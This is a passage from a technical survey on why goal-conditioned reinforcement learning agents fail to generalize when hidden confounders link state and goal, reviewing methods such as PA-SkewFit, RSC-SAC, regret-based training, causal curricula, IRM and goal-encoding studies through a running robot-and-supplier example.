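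| An ordinary agent that trains only on cubes, with random trays | How large the gap is with no link at all |

Suppose that at 95% matching the ordinary agent succeeds on 60% of the test orders, and DSAP with the real supplier succeeds on 90%. If DSAP with its learned graph reaches 87%, it has recovered 27 points of the 30-point gap, but if it reaches only 63%, the graph is a poor substitute for z. The transition graph is the same for both suppliers, so averaging over graphs shouldn't recover any of the gap. If DSAP still did well, and was also ahead at 50% matching, where there is no link to remove, the graph would probably be helping by constraining the abstraction.

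Experiments need to test the strength of the correlation and the number of counterexamples separately. A set of 1,000 orders with 90% matching and a set of 10,000 orders with 99% matching each contain 100 counterexamples. If agents trained on the two sets transfer equally well, the number of counterexamples matters more than the strength of the correlation.

Ten seeds per agent would not be enough for the finer comparisons. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across seeds, ten seeds per agent are enough to reliably detect a difference of about 13 points, but a difference of 5 points requires about 63 seeds per agent.

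## Does training on varied or worst-case environments close the gap?

If agents fail because they see too few combinations of features in training, the obvious remedy is to train them in more varied environments. Replay buffers and random actions helped agents in some small grid worlds, but they only add variety to the agent's own behaviour. Varying the environment can also change things the agent can't influence, such as a block's shape or its supplier.

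### Familiar states that look different

Han, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs*, studied agents that receive both their surroundings and their goals as images. Their model, the goal-conditioned block MDP, extends the block MDP to many goals, which all the environments share. In environment e, the image x depends on the state s and an environmental factor b, such as the background or the surface of the desk:

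x = xᵉ(s, b).

The factor b may change over time, but it never affects how s changes. Some optimal policy π_G therefore acts the same way in every environment. After training in N environments, an agent with policy π can fall short of π_G in a new environment t by at most

J_t(π_G) − J_t(π) ≤ (1/N) Σᵢ εᵢ + λ + δ + d.

J_t is the share of time that a policy spends at its goal in t, with later steps counting for less.

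| Term | What it measures | What makes it small |
|---|---|---|
| (1/N) Σᵢ εᵢ | How much the agent's actions differ from those of π_G in training | Ordinary training |
| λ | How much the best policy the network can represent still differs from π_G, in training and in t | A suitable network |
| δ | The largest difference between two training environments, from the policy's point of view | An encoder that ignores b |
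| d | The difference between t and the closest match that the training environments provide | Varied training environments |

Calculating δ and d involves comparing how much any two policies that the network can represent disagree in each environment. If two policies choose different actions on 5% of images with a white background and 40% of images with a black one, those two environments are at least 35 percentage points apart.

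Han and colleagues reduce this bound with what they call perfect alignment. An encoder Φ is perfectly aligned if two images get the same encoding exactly when they show the same state:

Φ(xᵉ(s)) = Φ(xᵉ′(s′)) if and only if s = s′.

The term δ and the part of λ that concerns the training environments then disappear. The terms for the new environment remain, because an encoder that aligns states across three training backgrounds can still encode them incorrectly against a fourth.

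Learning such an encoder requires images of the same state from different environments, but the agent has no labels showing which images match. Han and colleagues get matching images through aligned sampling, which repeats a sequence of actions from one environment in the others. Because the dynamics are the same everywhere, the robot arm should be in the same state after the tenth action in each environment. Training pulls the encodings of these matched images together. It also pushes the encodings of randomly chosen images apart, since otherwise the encoder could give every image the same code. Replayed actions need to supply only about 15% of the data.

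They added this to Skew-Fit, an algorithm that compresses images into short codes and rewards the robot for bringing its current code closer to the goal's. The result is PA-SkewFit (PA-SF). They trained agents in three environments with fixed backgrounds and tested them in new ones, some with videos playing in the background. The table gives the final error averaged over seven seeds, so lower is better.

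| Method | Reach | Door | Push | Pickup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skew-Fit | 0.111 | 0.194 | 0.086 | 0.037 |
| Skew-Fit with artificially altered images | 0.105 | 0.162 | 0.082 | 0.040 |
| DBC | 0.185 | 0.320 | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| MISA | 0.239 | 0.255 | 0.099 | 0.043 |
| PA-SF | 0.076 | 0.106 | 0.069 | 0.028 |
| Skew-Fit trained directly in a single environment | 0.055 | 0.057 | 0.054 | 0.020 |

If the bottom row is the best achievable result, PA-SF removes between 53% and 64% of Skew-Fit's excess error. Han and colleagues also tested versions of PA-SF with parts removed. The versions with better-aligned encodings had lower test errors, even though most versions did about equally well in training. This is good evidence that alignment caused the improvement.

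DBC and MISA (the method from the 2020 paper on block MDPs) both did worse than plain Skew-Fit, even though they received the true distance to the goal as their reward. Han and colleagues suspect that bisimulation is poorly suited to these tasks because it applies to one reward at a time, so the agent would need a separate encoder for every goal. Perfect alignment keeps all states distinct, so it works for any goal.

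The assumptions behind PA-SF exclude the hidden variables in Wang and colleagues' explanation. They require every image to determine its state, and the state to change in the same, nearly deterministic way in every environment. They also require goals to be drawn independently of the environment, so training has no dependence between them to remove.

These assumptions fail if one training environment has cubes, another has spheres, and the designer treats shape as part of the background. With the earlier success rates, a replayed pinch lifts 90% of cubes and 20% of spheres, so the results differ in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of replays. Training would then pull the encoding of a lifted block towards that of a block still on the table.

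Newer methods also focus on appearance. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) pulls together encodings of the same state under different viewing conditions and pushes encodings of different states apart only until their squared distance reaches 0.5. *VIGOR* (2026) notes that earlier methods for learning a model of the environment usually need distractions in training or adaptation at test time. It instead trains on clean scenes and artificially alters the images.

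### Breaking links between parts of the state

A car that has trained on heavy traffic by day and light traffic by night may fail when a special event fills the roads after dark. In the model that Ding and colleagues use in *Seeing is not Believing*, the hidden variable behind such links, c, takes a new value at every step:

next sᵢ ~ Pᵢ(· | s, a, c), with c ~ P_c.

The reward doesn't depend on c. The agent should choose the policy with the highest value under the worst distribution of c within a distance σ of the training distribution:

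max over π of [ min over P within σ of P_c of V(π, P) ].

In the supplier example, let c determine whether an order's colour and shape match, and let the state include the tray's colour. If 5% of training orders are mismatched and the designer allows for a shift of 30 percentage points, up to 35% may be mismatched. Choosing the grip by colour then succeeds 95% of the time in training but only 65% in the worst case, while choosing it by shape always succeeds.

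Standard robust training instead prepares for small disturbances in any direction, regardless of which variables change together. Ding and colleagues prove that it does much worse on some tasks. If c can shift by more than half, their policy's worst-case reward is at least T/8 higher, where T is both the number of steps and the largest possible total reward. They constructed these tasks for the proof, so the theorem doesn't show how common such tasks are.

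An agent can't change c directly, so their algorithm, RSC-SAC, alters recorded states. It picks one variable i at random and replaces its value with the value from another recorded state k, chosen to maximise

(difference in variable i)² / (sum of squared differences in the other variables).

Suppose a daytime state has brightness 0.9, traffic 0.8 and speed 0.5, and the algorithm has to change the brightness. Another daytime state, with values 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, scores 0.01 / 0.01 = 1. A night state, with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, scores 0.64 / 0.36 = 1.8. The algorithm therefore copies the night state's brightness, which creates a dark road with heavy traffic, a combination that never occurred. A learned model with a sparse causal graph then predicts the next state and the reward, and the agent trains on a mixture of real and altered data. In practice, RSC-SAC trains on varied links between state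 variables rather than searching for the worst distribution in the formula.

Two of the eight tests involve something close to a link between state and goal. In Stack, the block and its target position are on the same side of the table in training and on opposite sides in the test, according to the project page of Ding and colleagues. In Wipe, the position of a red block indicates which diagonal strip of the table is dirty, and the test reverses this relationship. A score of 1 in the results table equals the reward that SAC, the ordinary algorithm, gets when the training links hold.

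| Method | Training links, average of eight tasks | Altered links, average of eight tasks | Altered Stack | Altered Wipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Robust training with random noise | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| DBC | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| RSC-SAC | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

RSC-SAC loses little reward when the links change, while SAC loses more than half. Training with random noise did not help on average. DBC's low scores are less informative because it had already learned poorly with the training links.

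SAC with a sparsity penalty on its weights transferred better when the link involved an irrelevant feature, but not when it joined two relevant ones, as in Stack. Sparsity alone therefore can't explain the result. On one driving task, RSC-SAC's score fell from 1.02 to 0.66 without its state perturbations and to 0.51 without the causal graph. Both seem to matter, which supports the idea that a graph is a useful constraint even if it can't replace a hidden variable.

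Swapping values can also break real causal links. If the gripper is holding a block, changing only the block's position produces a block that floats beside the gripper. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that such swaps can reduce performance. They found that the agent failed with both the training links and the altered links when they altered more than 80% of the data. They tested the method only on short lists of variables, not images. The swaps use only recorded values, so they can't turn a cube into a sphere if every recorded block is a cube.

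### Searching for the environments an agent handles worst

Random variation may produce the important cases too rarely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who used mazes to show how rare counterexamples can be before an agent ignores them, also tested training methods that search for such cases. These methods use regret, the difference between the best possible reward in an environment and the agent's reward there. A second program chooses environments where the agent's regret is high, and the agent learns to reduce that regret.

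Regret is a better guide than low reward for choosing training environments. If some blocks are too heavy for the robot to lift, a program that selected for low reward would send only those, and the robot would learn nothing. Their regret is zero because no policy could have done better. A mismatched order has a regret of 1 for a robot that chooses its grip by colour.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret loses at most ε under any distribution of the environments that the program can generate. With ε = 0.05, ordinary training may stop once the robot has learned the colour rule, but regret-based training can't, because the robot must also succeed on at least 95% of the mismatched orders.

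In the grid-world experiments, agents trained with regret-based methods pursued the wrong goal less often than agents trained on randomly sampled environments. The regret-based methods still failed in some cases, though the more advanced versions failed less.

The theorem assumes that the agent can see which environment it is in. A robot that can't see shape will have some regret whatever it does. Pinching scores 60 points less than cupping on spheres, and cupping scores 40 points less than pinching on cubes. The best compromise for a single attempt is to pinch with probability 0.4 and cup otherwise, which loses 24 points on average for either shape.

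The designer must also be able to generate the revealing environments and reward the agent correctly in them. Huang and colleagues' worst-case bounds don't require this, but they address a different problem, confounded recordings.

### Practice tasks that remove useful information

Changing the environment can also do harm. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2024), in *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning*, studied curricula, in which an agent practises on easier tasks before the real one. Their main example is a version of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. At every step, a hidden variable U makes the box yellow with probability 1/4 or blue with probability 3/4. Pushing the box into the goal earns 10 points if U is set to yellow and loses 10 if U is set to blue. Every other step loses 0.1 points. The agent should therefore wait beside the goal until the box turns yellow, which takes three extra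 steps on average.

A designer might try to simplify the game by keeping the box yellow. But the reward depends on U, and painting the box doesn't change U. Pushing the yellow box then earns on average

10 × 1/4 − 10 × 3/4 = −5.

| Practice task | Average reward for pushing a yellow box into the goal | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| The original game | +10 | To push when the box is yellow |
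| The box is always yellow | −5 | Never to push |
| The box starts beside the goal | +10 | To push when the box is yellow |

Giving the box a random colour would do the same damage, because colour would no longer reveal U. Breaking a correlation therefore helps only if the agent won't need it later. A method that keeps only the causal ancestors of the reward could make a similar mistake, since the colour reveals the reward without causing it. (The guarantee for that method doesn't cover this game, because the agent can't observe the whole state.)

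Li and colleagues give a test for safe changes that uses the causal diagram. Draw an extra node for the change, with an arrow into the variable it alters. The change is safe for an action if, once we hold the action and the agent's inputs fixed, no open path leads from the extra node to any later reward. For the colour, the path is

change → colour ← U → reward.

Two arrows point to the colour, which is one of the agent's inputs. Holding the colour fixed opens the path, so the change is unsafe. Moving the box at the start passes the test because the agent sees the box's position, and that input blocks the path. The researchers prove that the best decisions in a safe practice task are also the best in the real task, for situations that can occur in both.

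The order of training tasks also matters. In another example, one safe task teaches the right first action and another teaches the right second action, but each spoils what the agent learned from the other. Alternating between them never produces a good policy. Starting with the last action and working backwards solves this, because each task then preserves the decisions the agent has already learned. In Sokoban, the box would start beside the goal in the first task and gradually further away in later ones.

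When four existing programs that generate practice tasks were allowed to change the box's colour, agents trained on those tasks failed to learn the real game. When the unsafe changes were removed, agents trained with all four programs learned it and did better than an agent that had practised only the real game. The results were similar in a maze where the goal's colour shows whether it is ready. The method doesn't require measurements of U, but the designer has to know the causal diagram in advance.

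### Recombining familiar parts

Two other methods try to learn parts that an agent can use in new combinations. Lin and colleagues designed BECAUSE for recordings with two kinds of hidden confounder. One links states to the actions of whoever made the recordings, and the other influences how the environment changes. Its model of the environment is

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ M μ(s′),

where φ and μ are learned descriptions and M is a matrix with few nonzero entries, which serves as the causal graph. BECAUSE estimates M separately for batches of recordings and combines the estimates in a weighted average to reduce the influence of the confounders. When it plans, it subtracts an uncertainty score from each predicted reward. A step with a predicted reward of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.6 therefore looks worse than one with a reward of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.1.

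| Version of BECAUSE | Success in nine familiar tasks | Success in nine changed tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 73.3% | 43.0% | 30 points |
| Without subtracting uncertainty | 64.4% | 32.4% | 32 points |
| Without searching for a causal graph | 57.9% | 33.2% | 25 points |

The graph and the cautious planning improve success in both kinds of task, but a large gap remains. Only the change in the Lift tasks breaks a correlation, while the other tasks add doors or change the number of pedestrians. Lin and colleagues assume that the causal graph stays the same between training and test, so the method isn't meant for hidden variables that switch arrows on or off.

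*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) infers a reward from expert demonstrations, separating the goal from the environment's dynamics. It is meant for new environments whose dynamics, such as friction, and goal, such as a running speed, each appear in the demonstrations but never together. One encoder learns to give similar codes to states with the same dynamics, whatever the goal, and another does the same for states with the same goal, whatever the dynamics. A state's reward is the sum of its similarities to the expert's states in the two codes.

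On four simulated bodies, agents trained with this reward reached 93% to 97% of the expert's return in new combinations, compared with at most 92% for the other methods. Using a single encoder for both factors cut the result on a four-legged body from 93% to 27%. Separating the factors helped, but the method also used a fifth of the states from an expert's run in the new combination. The next table shows how much these examples mattered for a simulated running robot.

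| Share of the expert's states from the new combination | Return relative to the expert |
|---|---|
| 20% | 95% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 5% | 27% |
| None | 4% |

Every method failed when given no examples. Gui and colleagues also supply labels for the dynamics, the goal and the stage of the task, and they let the agent practise in the new environment using the inferred reward. In the supplier example, this would be like telling the robot each block's shape, showing it some mismatched orders and then letting it practise on more. A robot that meets a new combination without warning gets none of this help.

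### How much variety is enough?

Suppose a designer trains the supplier robot in 1,000 rooms with different wallpaper, lighting and cameras, but the same two suppliers serve every room. The tray's colour predicts the block's shape equally well in every room, so a method that selects stable relationships will keep the colour rule. Adding one room with different suppliers, whose colours and shapes match in only 75% of orders, would show that the relationship isn't stable. That room is more useful for this purpose than the other 1,000 because it varies the hidden cause.

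Large robot datasets have a similar problem. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined Open X-Embodiment, which has over a million recorded episodes from many separately collected datasets. Three models trained on it picked up a can of Coke when told to put a spoon on a towel, because the scene resembled the dataset with the can. In a real-robot test, they trained a model on one instruction from viewpoint A and another from viewpoint B. When given the second instruction from viewpoint A, the model carried out the first.

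For two datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common, they measure the link between task and viewpoint as

4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety of tasks and viewpoints within each dataset, in bits. With one task and one viewpoint per dataset, C is 0 and the link is 1, its maximum. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the link falls to 0.33. But the viewpoint still reveals with certainty which four tasks are possible. To remove that information, the datasets have to share viewpoints or tasks, and Xing and colleagues accordingly recommend overlap as well as variety. They also report that carefully chosen alterations to existing images made models rely less on such shortcuts.

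Even the right kind of variation may not be enough with few environments. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced IRM, a method that looks for features on which the same predictor works best in every training environment. IRM's guarantee requires the number of environments to grow with the number of parameters in the representation, although two environments were often enough in the paper's experiments.

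*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that, for linear models, IRM finds the right features if there are more training environments than features whose relationship to the answer varies between environments. Otherwise, it relies on some of the varying features, even with unlimited data from each environment.

For example, suppose a robot must distinguish spheres from cubes, and two background measurements differ between the shapes. In one laboratory, the first measurement is 1 unit higher for spheres and the second is 3 units higher. In another, the first is 3 units higher and the second is 1 unit higher. Neither difference is stable, but the sum of the measurements is 4 units higher for spheres in both laboratories. If the measurements are equally noisy everywhere, IRM can select the sum as a stable feature. In a third laboratory where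 both measurements are 1 unit lower for spheres, the sum is 2 units lower, so the robot will tend to mistake spheres for cubes. Training in the third laboratory as well would have shown that the sum is not stable.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can score almost perfectly on IRM's training objective and still be wrong nearly every time when the correlations reverse. To avoid this, the training environments must roughly cover the test environments, which is the difficulty IRM was supposed to overcome. The same holds for several proposed alternatives. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes another failure, in which a simplified form of IRM accepts the wrong features even though two environments contain enough information to identify the stable ones.

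These theorems concern classification, so none applies directly to PA-SF, which matches states by replaying actions. An agent also has an advantage over a classifier because it can try a grip and find out whether it works, but only in the environments it has. Training on only three backgrounds removed more than half of Skew-Fit's excess error, but the researchers knew that the background was irrelevant and varied it deliberately. When a variable is hidden, the designer may not know what to vary.

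## Would a better encoding of the state or of the goal be enough?

An agent can fail on new goals even when its data include every relevant feature and the environment stays the same, because the features may reach the network in a form that makes the right behaviour hard to learn. Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, attribute such failures to errors in how learned value estimates generalise. They combine a value network whose structure suits the task with a planner that sets intermediate goals. Their method gave the best results on 20 of 22 datasets from OGBench, a collection of simulated tasks in which agents learn from recorded data how to reach goals. This explanation involves no hidden variable, so if it is right, a better encoding should raise success without any change to the data.

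### Describing a goal by its distance from everywhere else

Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, set two requirements for an encoding of the goal. It must contain enough information for an optimal policy (sufficiency), and it must stay the same when irrelevant details such as the background change (noise invariance). Their encoding meets both requirements by giving the goal's distance from every state. They define the distance as

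d*(s, g) = log_γ V*(s, g),

where V* is the best discounted reward an agent can expect if it starts in s and receives 1 on reaching g. When every action has a certain result, d* is the number of steps on the shortest route.

In the corridor of five squares, the goal of square 3 is encoded as the list (2, 1, 0, 1, 2), and the goal of square 5 as (4, 3, 2, 1, 0). If the agent is on square 4 and receives the first list, it should go left, because the square on its left is at distance 0, worth 0.9⁰ = 1, and the square on its right is at distance 2, worth 0.9² = 0.81. The proof of sufficiency uses the same comparison for any environment. Noise invariance holds if the reward depends only on the underlying state, because two photographs of the same scene with different wallpaper are then equally far from everywhere and have the same encoding.

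Most environments have too many states for a complete list, so Park and colleagues train two networks, ψ for states and φ for goals, so that the product ψ(s)ᵀφ(g) approximates a transformed version of the distance. They then give φ(g), usually 256 numbers, to an ordinary goal-reaching algorithm in place of the goal.

The first test used Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button switches that button and its neighbours. The agent learned faster and solved more puzzles when it received each board as a list of exact distances from 64 random boards than when it received the board itself. The distances identified each board uniquely, so the improvement came from presenting the same information differently. But the agent received both its current board and its goal in this form, so the test can't show which of the two mattered.

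With the learned version, average success on 13 OGBench tasks rose from 34% to 41% for the GCIVL algorithm and from 33% to 39% for contrastive RL. With GCIVL, success at moving two cubes rose from 35% to 60%, but success at dribbling a ball to a target fell from 47% to 31%. On two puzzles with camera images, success fell from 22% and 65% to zero. An agent with raw goal images also scored zero on these puzzles when its network processed the current and goal images separately, so the separate processing is the likely cause.

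Another test added random noise to the goals at test time, which changed how they looked, and the distance-based encoding was more robust than the raw goal. A change from cubes to spheres is harder to handle because no sequence of actions turns a cube into a sphere, so every distance from a cube scene to a lifted sphere is infinite. Recordings of cubes also contain no evidence about the distances between scenes with spheres.

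### Preserving the best action instead of the value

Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, argue that encodings built from values can keep the wrong information. Let S be the state, G the goal, A the best action and Z the encoding of the goal, which may also depend on the state. They call Z action-sufficient if

I(A; G | S, Z) = 0,

which means that once the state and the encoding are known, the goal adds no information about the best action. Value sufficiency is the same condition with the value V in place of A.

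Neither condition implies the other. Suppose an agent in the corridor can move left or right, and each attempt ends when the agent reaches its goal.

| Encoding of the goal | Number of codes | Preserves the value? | Preserves the best action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal's square | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Squares in groups: 1–2, 3–4, 5 | 3 | No | Yes |
| The goal's distance from the agent | 5 | Yes | No |
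| The goal's direction from the agent | 2 | No | Yes |

The groups work because an agent heading for square 3 or 4 can follow a single rule: go right from squares 1, 2 and 3, and left from squares 4 and 5. It always reaches its goal by the shortest route, whether it stops there or passes through. The distance fails because, from square 3, it is the same for a goal on square 2 as for one on square 4.

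An encoding that depends only on the goal and preserves every value can't merge any goals. Hyeon and colleagues prove this for a value that is 0 when the agent is at its goal and negative everywhere else. If goals g₁ and g₂ had the same encoding, their values would have to agree from every state, including g₁ itself. The value of being at g₁ with goal g₁ is 0, so the value of being at g₁ with goal g₂ would also be 0, which is possible only if g₁ and g₂ are the same.

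If the goal is a camera image, such an encoding has to keep information about the wallpaper. This is compatible with Park and colleagues' theorem on noise invariance because the two results assume different rewards. Park and colleagues count the goal as reached when the underlying state matches, so two images with different wallpaper can both have the best possible value from the same state.

Hyeon and colleagues learn an action-sufficient encoding by training the encoder together with the policy that predicts recorded actions. They prove that the information about the action missing from the encoding is at most the gap between the policy's prediction loss and the lowest possible loss. They test this approach in HIQL, a hierarchical method in which one policy proposes an intermediate goal and another chooses the movements to reach it.

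| OGBench task | Success with an encoding learned from values | Success with an encoding learned from actions |
|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 26% | 42% |
| Three cubes | 16% | 41% |
| Four cubes | 1% | 28% |
| Everyday objects | 56% | 78% |
| Cubes, from camera images | 5% | 53% |

When given unencoded goals, which lose no information, the method scored only 27% with two cubes and 23% with three. Hyeon and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant detail, which makes intermediate goals harder to predict. The choice of algorithm also matters, since a simpler one without intermediate goals scored 69% with two cubes.

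The guarantee depends on which states and goals occur together in training. In the supplier example with perfect matching, the block already reveals the tray, so even an encoding that is the same for every goal is action-sufficient. When the suppliers change their habits, a robot with that encoding takes half the blocks to the wrong tray.

### The same code on the goal side and the state side

In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) asked how much an agent would gain from a perfect description of its goal. They used five OGBench mazes, in which a point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid has to reach a given place. Because each maze is a known grid, they could calculate exact distances from up to 256 landmarks and use them in place of Park and colleagues' learned encoding.

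They trained agents with GCIVL, which estimates values and then copies the recorded actions that led to better results than expected, and with contrastive RL, which learns to recognise the states that follow an action. Exact distances made no clear difference in six of nine comparisons, helped in two and hurt in one. In the large ant maze, GCIVL's success rate was 32.2% with the learned encoding and 30.0% with exact distances, and contrastive RL's was 82.2% with the learned encoding and 80.8% with exact distances.

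Adding enough noise to the distances to reverse the ranking of distant goals lowered success in the large ant maze by only 6.4 points for GCIVL and 5.1 for contrastive RL, and neither drop was distinguishable from zero. Sakib and colleagues then gave each cell of the maze a list of random numbers, which identified the cell but contained no distances. GCIVL succeeded 31.9% of the time when given the list for its goal's cell.

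Next, they gave the network the code for the agent's current cell along with its usual observation. The table shows GCIVL's success in the large ant maze.

| Code | On the goal side | On the state side |
|---|---|---|
| Exact distances | 30.0% | 64.7% |
| Random numbers | 31.9% | 71.5% |

The benefit of the random code was thus 39.6 points larger on the state side than on the goal side. For contrastive RL, adding exact distances on the state side raised success from 80.8% to 89.9%, while adding them on the goal side gave no clear gain.

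A code for each cell requires a map, but an encoding that needs no map worked even better. It combines the agent's two coordinates in 128 random proportions and adds the sine and cosine of each combination to the observation. With these position features, GCIVL's success rate rose from 32.2% to 83.9% in the large ant maze and roughly doubled in the humanoid maze.

The gain from the position features doesn't come from a larger network, since doubling the width of the policy network lowered success by 0.4 points. Rescaling the coordinates doesn't explain it either, since that reduced success to 7.1%. The position features also worked without any special goal encoding, raising success from 15.7% to 71.0%.

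One plausible reason for the gain is that only two of the ant's 29 observed numbers give its position, so the network has trouble telling places apart. In the point maze, where position makes up two of four numbers, the researchers' changes to the encoding didn't help. It is still puzzling that the most slowly varying sines and cosines worked best, while exact distances, which also vary smoothly between neighbouring cells, were the least useful state code. Sakib and colleagues leave the mechanism open, and say that the benefits don't extend to manipulation tasks.

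Better information about the goal can help if the network is able to use it. When the researchers switched to a network in which the state determines which of the goal's distances receive attention, success with exact distances rose from 30.0% to 63.2%, while success with the learned encoding rose only from 32.2% to 36.1%.

All these agents learned from the same recordings, so any misleading link between state and goal created by a hidden confounder was still present when success rose to 83.9%. That link alone therefore can't have caused the original failures. Such a link may well exist, because the policy's training goals always came from later in the same recording, but nobody measured it or varied it between training and test.

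### Filtering out irrelevant state features

In *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, CBM needs a causal model to decide which variables to keep. Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, tried something much simpler. They multiply each input xᵢ by a learned weight between 0 and 1,

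x̃ᵢ = σ(θᵢ)·xᵢ,

where σ squashes any number θᵢ into that range. Every weight starts at 0.5. The same weights apply in every state, and training adjusts them using only the ordinary reinforcement learning objective.

They tested this mask on 12 simulated control tasks with 40 irrelevant variables added to the observation. Half were random noise and half were calculated from the agent's action. With the mask, three standard algorithms (SAC, TD3 and PPO) recovered much of the performance they had lost to the extra variables, measured against an agent that received only the relevant ones. CBM did about as well as the mask on the two kinds of body from its original experiments, but much worse on average across all 12 tasks. The mask failed completely when the policy's loss and the value estimate's loss both adjusted the same weights.

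Senapati and Hanna also show why irrelevant inputs do harm even with unlimited data. Suppose a network has to learn y = mx + 2 and also receives a random number d between 0 and 1. Because d averages 0.5, it can partly replace the constant 2. While the weight on d is 1, training moves the network's constant term towards 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The network eventually learns the right answer, but more slowly. The irrelevant input therefore makes learning harder even when there is no correlation that later breaks.

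In the tests of SAC and TD3, the researchers drew new average noise levels and a new formula connecting actions to irrelevant variables. A policy that relied on the old formula would have done badly, so this is a modest test of transfer. But none of the added variables predicted a goal or served as a proxy for a needed feature. The mask keeps variables that improve reward during training. Shape doesn't do this in the supplier example with perfect matching, so the mask could drop it.

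Camera images require a different approach, because no single pixel is always irrelevant. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, introduce VIBES, which learns an approximate bisimulation without measuring distances between states. An encoder turns everything the agent has seen and done into a short description z. Training maximises

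E[ Σ ( log p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) − log q(zₜ | full history) + log p(rₜ | zₜ, aₜ) ) ].

The last term measures how well the description predicts the reward. The other two terms compare a model p, which predicts the next description from the current one, with a model q, which can use the full history. If q predicts better, the current description is missing useful information from the history. For example, if a robot can't see an object's shape, the result of one pinch helps to predict the result of the next, so q would predict better than p until the encoder included the first result in the description.

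A description that kept everything would also satisfy this objective. Freed and colleagues make the encoder leave things out by fixing the size of the description and adding a little noise to it, which limits how much information it can carry.

VIBES was tested on six control tasks with changing colours, a moving camera and background videos that it hadn't seen in training. It averaged a return of 701, compared with 599 for the next best method and 68 for DBC, the earlier bisimulation method. VIBES averaged 606 without the rival model and 417 with an objective that reconstructs the image instead. About two thirds of the improvement over reconstruction therefore didn't depend on the rival model.

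VIBES had its largest lead on a task in which an arm has to reach a target that moves between episodes (930 against 598 for the next best method). The target's position affects the reward, so the description has to include it. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that VIBES learns a description for one reward function and must learn a new one when the reward changes. It has the same weakness as DBC for goals outside the range covered by that reward.

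A larger study, *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), raises doubts about how much bisimulation contributes to such methods. It compared DBC and four related methods in 370 combinations of task and distraction. Plain SAC and DeepMDP, which are simpler, were strong competitors. DeepMDP trains an encoder to predict rewards and its own next output. SimSR, the best method on tasks where observations are lists of variables, owed much of its success to the same kind of self-prediction and to rescaling its features. Training encoders only to match behavioural distances added little to their ability to filter out distractions.

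### What changed between training and testing

These experiments can say different things about transfer, depending on what the researchers changed.

| Experiment | Change at test time | Did the test break a link between state and goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Dual goal representations | Set test goals, with added noise in one test | Not deliberately |
| Action-sufficient encodings | Set test goals | Not deliberately |
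| Codes on the goal or state side | Five set goals in the same maze | Not deliberately |
| Input mask | Redrawn irrelevant variables for SAC and TD3 | No |
| VIBES | New background videos in the control tasks | No |
| Behavioural metrics | Unfamiliar distractions in 56 of 370 combinations | No |

Luo and colleagues' model of the tasks assumes that distractions develop independently of the relevant state and never affect the reward. Testing with new backgrounds can show whether an encoder ignores irrelevant detail, but not what happens when a hidden supplier makes one relevant feature predict another.

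An encoding could still affect whether an agent learns such a shortcut. In the supplier example with 95% matching and a penalty of 0.06 per feature, a policy using only colour scored 0.89 and one using colour and shape scored 0.88. Suppose a clearer encoding reduces the penalty for shape to 0.04. The policy using both features then scores 1.00 − 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.90, so training favours it, although the link between state and goal is as strong as before. With perfect matching, the colour-only policy scores 0.94, which is still higher.
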